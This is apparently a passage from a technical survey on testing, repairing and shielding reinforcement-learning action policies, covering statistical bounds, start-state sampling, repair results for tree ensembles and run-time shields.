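By default, PyDSMC uses methods that need fewer runs but do not guarantee the stated confidence. This matters most for rare failures. If 1,000 runs contain no failure, the usual normal approximation gives an interval of zero width, as if failure were impossible. The Clopper–Pearson method, which does guarantee the stated confidence, gives an upper limit of about 0.0037. In one of the published examples, an agent has to cross a grid without hitting moving obstacles. Its collision probability is reported as an interval from 0.0 to 0.0, and this result met the tool's precision requirement after 1,000 runs.

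The same agent reaches its goal in only 49 per cent of runs. Gros and colleagues conclude from the long runs that it often stands still until time runs out, so its low collision rate is weak evidence that it avoids obstacles well while moving.

### Why the start states need probabilities

A statistical estimate is an average over runs, so it depends on how often the tester draws each start state. In the probabilistic version of the cart that can move back only from position 2, the failure probability is 0 from (1, 0), 0.1 from (2, 0) and 0.19 from (3, 0). If the tester draws all three equally often, the average is about 0.097. If 98 per cent of the runs start in (1, 0) and 1 per cent in each of the others, the average is 0.0029. A proved upper bound that holds for every start state must be at least 0.19.

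A start condition such as "x ≥ 1 and y = 0" specifies the possible start states but not their probabilities, so the tester has to choose them. This choice can hide serious failures. If a Transport policy always failed from one of its 11.7 million start states and never from the others, a tester who sampled uniformly would expect to see one failure in 11.7 million runs.

Estimating how often accidents happen also requires outcomes to occur with their true probabilities, so runs from a fuzzer that favours bad outcomes help to find accidents but do not show their frequency.

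| Result | What follows from it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| a failing run | the policy can fail from that start state | the model or simulator allowing only possible outcomes |
| a failing run with a fault | the policy made an avoidable mistake | a correct decision about which states are safe |
| a fuzzer that finds no failure | no failure occurred in the runs it tried | – |
| a statistical bound | average failure probability is below the bound, with stated confidence | independent runs with realistic start states and outcomes |
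| a worst-case proof | no possible run fails | a model that includes every possible outcome, and a correct verifier |

A statistical bound usually also covers only a limited number of steps. If each run stops after 100 steps, the bound does not cover an accident at step 101.

### Retraining and repair

Developers can continue training a policy on the situations in which it failed. Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025) use test results in reinforcement learning to do this in *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*. In *On Picking Good Policies*, Eisenhut, Fišer and colleagues (2025) use tests to choose between policies during and after training, and report that this yields good policies more reliably.

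Retraining may not remove a known fault and may introduce new ones, so the retrained policy needs fresh tests. Scores recorded during training are a poor substitute because they include exploratory actions and come from a policy that is still changing. In two examples, Gros and colleagues found that the policy with the best training score performed substantially worse than another policy from the same training run.

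For tree ensembles, the repair method of Cascioli and colleagues guarantees that the policy no longer makes the decisions identified as faults. To check whether the policies also became safer elsewhere, they tested them from 10,000 start states not used in the repair, or from all the start states if there were too few. From each, they listed every reachable state or, if there were too many, sampled 100 runs. The table shows some of the results.

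| Task | Unsafe start states, before → after | Runs that reach the goal, before → after | Final policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 blocks, cost-ignoring | 1.1% → 0% | 92.0% → 77.7% | proved safe |
| 8 blocks, cost-aware | 1.3% → 0% | 91.8% → 37.3% | undecided |
| Beluga, 5 jigs | 100% → 0% | 69.4% → 100% | proved safe |
| Truck, one-way line, large | 100% → 1.2% | 0% → 98.8% | still unsafe |
| Truck, two-way icy line, small | 100% → 0% | 17.2% → 13.8% | proved safe |
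| Bouncing ball | 4.9% → 0% | 95.1% → 100% | undecided |

Cascioli and colleagues found good evidence that repair can make a policy safer in states it was not repaired for. On the large one-way line, the loop corrected 11,349 faults. When they changed only those decisions, 95.3 per cent of the start states remained unsafe, compared with 1.2 per cent when they adjusted the leaf scores.

Verifiers proved six of the repaired policies safe. For the policies they could not decide, "0%" means only that the evaluation found no failure. On the small icy line, a version of the loop that used only fuzzing left 29.3% of the start states unsafe. The full loop also used failing runs from a verifier, and verification proved its final policy safe.

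Repair can also make a policy less useful. Cascioli and colleagues report that Blocksworld was the only case where making policies safer also made them worse at reaching the goal, because the repaired policies kept looping. But their table also shows a small drop on the icy line. All these results are for tree ensembles, so they are weak evidence about repairing neural networks.

### Blocking bad actions at run time

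Another option is to leave the policy unchanged and add a *shield*, a program that replaces unsafe actions while the system runs. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair* (2025) contrasts shielding with penalties during training, which make unsafe behaviour less likely but cannot rule it out.

For the cart, the shield would replace forward with back in position 2. In general, it must allow only actions whose possible outcomes are all safe states. Every safe state that is not a goal has such an action, so an execution that begins in a safe state stays safe whichever action the network selects. This guarantee requires a correct model and an answer from the oracle before each action, but no analysis of the network.

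TarjanSafe or iPI could provide these answers in principle. Most of their decisions took less than a second in the experiments, but a few took much longer, which may be too slow for a moving vehicle. A shield that instead blocks only the faults found in earlier tests would be fast, but it would not prevent a fault that the tests had missed.
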